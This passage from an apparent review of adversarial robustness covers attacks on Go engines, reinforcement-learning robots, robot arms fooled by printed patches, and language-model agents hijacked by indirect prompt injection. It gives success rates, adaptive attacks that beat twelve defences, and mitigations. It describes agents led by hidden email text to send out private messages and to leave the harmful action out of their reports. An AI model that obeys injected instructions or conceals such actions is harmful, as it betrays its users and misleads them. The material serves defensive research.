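Ordinary training doesn't reliably make an engine more robust, either. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer engine, and a small convolutional engine trained for comparison, at many points during training. Both became more vulnerable to the cyclic adversaries early on and didn't appear to become less vulnerable as they grew stronger. The adversaries had trained against finished engines, though, so a new adversary might have found other ways to beat the early versions.

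In another zero-sum game, Gleave and colleagues' simulated runner got worse against an ordinary blocker after training against both that blocker and an adversary. A perfect runner could handle both, so this loss too must come from training or from the network's limits.

### When an altered observation hides something

An attacker who alters an agent's observations can create a trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance that training cannot remove. Suppose a warehouse robot must decide whether to drive or wait at a crossing where the signal light is green 90% of the time. Driving on green gives a reward of 1, driving on red causes a collision and gives −20, and waiting gives 0. A robot that drives on green and waits on red averages 0.9 per crossing.

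Now suppose an attacker can swap red and green in the robot's camera image. The trusting robot waits at every green light, drives at every red one, and earns −2 on average. A robot that always waits can't be harmed, but it earns nothing when nobody attacks. A robot that drives on half of the green lights it sees earns 0.45 normally and −1 under attack. The robot can't do well in both conditions, because the same image can come from either colour of light. Only more information would help, such as a second sensor or a memory of how long the light usually stays green.

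If the attacker can only darken the image slightly, red and green still look different and the conflict disappears. A robot that reads the colours correctly then takes the best action with or without an attack. In a December 2025 study, Li and colleagues build on this idea by assuming that the attacker may show only observations for which the best action is the same as in the true state. The best ordinary policy is then also the best one under attack, since no permitted observation changes its action.

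This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so its value depends on how many real tasks satisfy that assumption. Li and colleagues think most do. The SHIFT attack, which can erase a pedestrian from a driving scene, clearly violates it.

### Why training still gives up performance

If one policy is best both with and without an attacker, training should in principle be able to find it. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with worst-case training, which tries to maximise the return under the strongest permitted attacker. Both methods improve the policy in small steps and can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves. The paper proves, under several smoothness assumptions, that worst-case training approaches such a policy, but not that the policy is a good one.

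Worst-case training may settle on a robust policy with a low return. If each policy is a point on a map and its return is the height, this training lowers each point by the harm the strongest attacker could do. Robust policies hardly drop, but fragile ones drop far enough to form deep valleys. An agent on a low, robust hill may have to cross one of these valleys to reach a higher hill, and training that only climbs can't take it there. In a toy task with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a low value from about a third of the starting policies.

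Li and colleagues then trained the simulated robots from the earlier comparisons. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest average return under six attacks. SA-PPO is the earlier method that penalises changes in the agent's action, and BAR-PPO is Li and colleagues' own.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Worst-case training | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
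| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training reduced ordinary return by 32% to 72%. The Ant trained this way lost only about 4% of its return under attack, but that return was already low. On three of the four robots, BAR-PPO achieved a higher return under its worst attack than worst-case training did with no attack.

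Robust training does not typically cause such large losses. Without an attack, SA-PPO (2020) matched or beat ordinary PPO on three robots and fell only 5% short on HalfCheetah. Its weakness was its return under attack, particularly on Walker. The ordinary agents are also an imperfect baseline. Several defended agents did better than the ordinary one on Hopper, which suggests that the ordinary agent could have learned the task better.

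### A weaker attacker during training

To address this, Li and colleagues' BAR-PPO uses a weaker attacker, which changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible instead of minimising the agent's return. They prove that, for small changes by an attacker that follows gradients, the harm is at least roughly proportional to the shift in action probabilities, which makes the shift a reasonable substitute for the harm. The weaker attacker creates shallower valleys in the training objective, and the best policy stays the same under their assumption about observations.

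Changing only the attacker raised the return without an attack by 75% on Hopper and 156% on HalfCheetah compared with worst-case training, with gains on Walker and Ant in between. The worst return under attack rose by only 4% on Hopper but roughly tripled on HalfCheetah.

BAR-PPO also adds the ordinary training objective, with a weight that the developer chooses. This improved the unattacked return further, especially on HalfCheetah and Ant, but lowered the worst return on Walker and HalfCheetah, so some trade-off remained even with the new attacker.

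Li and colleagues also tested one of the two changes alone, adding the ordinary objective to worst-case training but keeping the strongest attacker. The unattacked return recovered to at least 90% of the ordinary agent's on every robot. On HalfCheetah it rose from 1,412 to 4,997, but the worst return stayed near 1,100, about a third of BAR-PPO's. So training for ordinary conditions as well restored most of the lost ordinary performance. The weaker attacker mattered mainly for robustness, a smaller role than the picture of hills and valleys suggests.

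Nie and colleagues' defence against altered actions uses two gradients, one for the ordinary return and one for the return under attack. They conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step along one then lowers the other return. The defence subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other.

For example, suppose a policy has two weights, and the gradients are (2, 0) for the ordinary goal and (−1, 1) for the robust one. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), improves the ordinary return but not robustness. After the correction, the gradients become (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 1), improves both. The correction can't help when every step that improves one goal harms the other, as with the robot at the crossing. But the two defended agents described earlier did better than ordinary ones even without an attack, so on those tasks it was still possible to improve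 both.

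## Do robots and language-model agents fail in the same way?

Robots and language-model agents fail in some of the same ways as image classifiers and Go engines. A printed pattern can make a real robot arm fail at a simple task, and a few sentences in an email can make a language-model agent act against its user's interests. Here too, many defences have stopped the attacks their developers expected and then failed against new ones. But failure is harder to define outside a game, and an operator can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do.

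### Printed patterns that stop a robot arm

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movements. An attacker can alter the model's observations without hacking the robot, by placing a printed patch or a small object in the workspace where the camera will see it. People can see the patch too, but a patterned sheet on a workbench may not alarm them.

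*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a test in which an 18 by 18 centimetre patch faced the overhead camera of a real robot arm. The arm ran OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights, and attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without an attack. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a similar test on a real Aloha robot, using an object designed to mislead two other models, RDT and Pi0.

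| Model and task | Success, no attack | Success, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, first task | 72% | 12% |
| OpenVLA, second task | 58% | 8% |
| RDT, grabbing a roller | 55% | 23% |
| RDT, adjusting a bottle | 65% | 28% |
| Pi0, grabbing a roller | 76% | 36% |
| Pi0, adjusting a bottle | 72% | 35% |

These robots failed in 24% to 45% of ordinary runs, and any unfamiliar object might have made them fail more often. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) separates the effect of adding an object from the effect of the attacker's pattern, in simulation and for an attacker who has OpenVLA's weights. The model failed in 23.5% of runs with nothing added to the scene, in 39.5% with an ordinary patch, and in all runs with the attacker's patch. The pattern therefore explains most of the failures, though clutter explains some.

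The same paper includes a test on a real Franka arm putting a slice of bread into a basket. When the researchers held the printed patch in the camera's view, the arm made the movement they had chosen and then stayed still. It resumed the task when they took the patch away and stopped again when they put it back. Like the experiment that blinded the simulated runner, this test is good evidence that what the model saw caused the failure.

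An attacker may not need access to the model's weights. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch prepared without access to the target model made a real robot fail in every run tested, although this was a demonstration and not a measured failure rate. According to the paper, real robots are harder to attack than simulated ones because they smooth their movements and their mechanics can make up for some bad decisions. On the Aloha robot, the attack kept 82% to 84% of the effect it had in simulation.

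The Franka arm failed whenever the patch was in view. In that respect it was more like an image classifier than a Go engine, which fails only after an opponent has spent a hundred moves building the position that triggers the mistake.

### Instructions hidden in the environment

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read while working for somebody else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. If the attack works, an agent told to summarise the inbox treats the request as part of its task and sends the messages to the attacker, who can try the same email on a thousand people.

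This is an attack through the environment. The email is in the inbox, so the agent's observation is accurate, and the attacker has only sent an email, which anyone may do, just as a Go player may place a stone. The agent is vulnerable because its model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same form, as a sequence of tokens, and has to distinguish which it should follow.

In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out with files and tools, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, as judged by a language model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition organised with several developers and government AI institutes in the UK and the US. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted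 as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. For example, an agent checking for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas. They had an advantage over most real attackers because they could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for.

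### One attempt or two hundred

Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, has turned the attacks that worked on many models into a benchmark. Anthropic's system card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
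| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These attacks are fixed, so a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones.

Gray Swan also has an attacking program, Shade, that learns from its failures. For a test on coding tasks, the company trained Shade on 40 scenarios, then evaluated the models on the same 40, giving Shade 200 attempts at each scenario. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All three models reasoned before answering. The probes are a filter that inspects a tool's output before the model acts on it.

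| Model | First Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

When only the attacker changed, Opus 5 went from resisting 97% of attempts to resisting 9%. The probes helped much more against a single attempt than against a persistent attacker. They cut the single-attempt success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but with 200 attempts Shade still broke 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. Anthropic considers this a stress test, since a real attacker could not practise on the exact task and would risk detection with every attempt.

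Fable 5.1's results also depend on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers any request that a safety filter suspects of involving hacking. This happened with about 64% of requests in the stronger test. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those may have contained easier attacks.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem to have become much better at resisting attacks. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.8% of single attempts, and at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. In the September system card, an attacker called Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts, although the attackers and scenarios may not be comparable.

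OpenAI's figures have changed less. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports 97.13% robustness for GPT-6 Sol in October, which implies an attack success rate of about 2.9%. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

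### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models, as some of the same researchers had done for image classifiers in 2018 and 2020. Their programs propose a piece of text, score how close it came to working, keep the best candidates and revise them. Reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

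| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Filters out text that looks like an attack | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an attack | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

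Attacks from a fixed collection had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. MELON held up slightly better against an attacker who did not know how it worked, with attacks succeeding 76% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern as in image classification, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and only training against newly optimised attacks gave lasting protection. This kind of training is harder to apply to text. An image attack can follow the gradient and needs about ten steps. Text changes in whole words, so the gradient is less useful for predicting which changes will work. One well-known method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of 20 tokens. Generating a new attack this way for every training example would require an enormous amount of computation.

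People are still better than programs at finding attacks on language-model agents. On a subset of the scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest collectively succeeded in all of them. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple algorithms beat defences far more effectively than any person could. In Go, a program found the cyclic attack, and people learned it afterwards.

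### More attacks, or more kinds of attack

KataGo learned to stop one ring at a time, and language models may have a similar difficulty. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden in which two attacking programs tried to hijack a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One program found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each program's attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

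The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its worst result was 19 hijacked tasks out of 40, against 11 for the other copy. A difference of eight tasks could easily be luck, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested. The researchers think a program that finds a working trick tends to reuse it in different words, so thousands of attacks may contain only a few ideas.

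The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, gives the attacking program an extra reward for using a technique it has not tried before. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. Standard attacks against the trained agent succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because the unprotected model failed them. The agent also completed slightly more ordinary tasks after training, 64.95% compared with 61.86% before.

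Tseng and colleagues proposed something similar for Go when they called for training attacks that are more varied and take less compute to generate. PIPETTE provides some evidence that variety helps, but it sorts attacks by technique and can reward only the techniques its attacking program can find.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Some defences do not rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacking program that tried to extract secrets and adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that depended on the model protecting itself eventually failed. The one that held was a check in ordinary program code, which inspected each answer before the user received it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Its task was unusually easy because the operator knew in advance what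 the secrets were, whereas there is no list of all the emails an agent should not send.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do next. For example, one model could plan the steps from the user's request alone, before reading any email. A second model would read the emails but could only fill in blanks in the plan, such as the date of a meeting. An attacker could still supply a false date, but could not add a step that forwards the user's messages.

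Such a design resembles a certificate because its protection does not depend on how cleverly the attacker writes. It also has a certificate's limits, since it covers only the harms that the plan rules out and makes the agent less useful. For example, a user who asks an agent to work through a colleague's list of tasks wants the text of the list to determine the steps.

In its browser products, Anthropic uses probes to inspect incoming content and a classifier to block dangerous actions before the agent takes them. With both filters on, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in none of 110 scenarios, compared with ten when both were off. But the attacks had been prepared against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the filters. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, the filters still need to be tested against an attacker who knows how both work.

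### Legal chess moves that produce illegal ones

Language models are sequence models, which predict the next item from the ones before it. In chess, an attacker can target a sequence model using only legal moves, and the rules make clear what counts as an error. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small models on written records of games. Some learned only to predict the next move, while others learned to predict which moves were legal, where the pieces stood, or both. Each model then played black against an attacker who made only legal moves and tried to make the model predict an illegal one.

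The strongest attack looks one move ahead. After the moves s so far, it plays

a* = the legal move a with the highest value of [ max over illegal b of M(b | s, a) ]

where M is the probability that the model gives to black's reply b. Suppose the attacker has three legal moves, after which the model's favourite illegal reply has a probability of 2%, 5% or 40%. The attacker plays the third. The attack succeeds as soon as an illegal move becomes the model's most likely reply. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, much like the gray-box attacks on KataGo.

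On ordinary test games, the models trained on the most data predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. One trained on ten million random games still made an illegal prediction in 97% of attacked games. For a model trained only to predict the next move in 16 million human games, the rate was just under 40% when attacks started from openings in its training data, and 86% when they started after 60 random legal moves.

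Balogh and Jelasity found that a chess model could be almost perfectly accurate on ordinary sequences and still fail in almost every attacked one. They suggest that a model trained on good games keeps choosing moves that lead to familiar positions, which hides how little it has learned about the rules. None of the 24 models was free of errors, though more training data reliably reduced them. The models are tiny by current standards, with 86 million weights, so their error rates are weak evidence about modern language models.

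The researchers also trained a simple readout to recover the position of the pieces from each model's internal activations. An attack aimed at confusing this readout worked poorly. When the attack caused an illegal move in the models with the most training data, the readout usually still showed that the move was illegal. These models apparently contained information about the board that they did not use when choosing a move.

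### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

The question of whether great ability brings robustness now applies directly to language models. The Go papers of 2023 and 2024 treated these models as mostly below human level, which made Go engines the natural place to study the question. That premise is out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

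So far the answer looks similar. In the competition, a model's score on a difficult science test was only weakly related to how well it resisted attacks, and that relation could have been due to chance. Among the Claude models, the more capable were also more robust. But in Anthropic's later coding test, Sonnet 5 resisted far more attempts than Opus 5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's raw ability.

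Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Go is zero-sum, but a language-model agent can complete both the attacker's task and the user's. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, often because it mistook the injected instructions for a legitimate first step. Measuring only task success, as the robot experiments did, would miss most of these attacks. Exploitability also has no direct counterpart for language-model agents, because there is no value of the game to compare with.

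There is also no agreed definition of a blunder. On *INFUSE*, 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to the language-model judge, and 15.4% according to fixed checks. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool automatic judges too, and they verified their own successful attacks by hand. Some of those attacks used text that looked like a routine office policy. A new employee might well have followed it, so it is unclear whether an agent that does the same has failed by the human standard that Tseng and colleagues proposed for Go.

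Language-model agents also have a far wider attack surface. In Go, KataGo and its opponent can only place a stone or pass. Injected text can reach a language-model agent through an email, a web page, a code repository or an advertisement in a screenshot. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which an attacker might exploit.

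Operators have options that a Go engine lacks during a game. They can remove a tool, require a person's approval before a payment, or replace the model. They can also keep the model's weights private, so that an attacker has to either practise where the operators can watch or prepare the attack on another model. Attacks prepared on weak models transferred poorly to strong ones. None of the benchmark's attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, an open model, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models.
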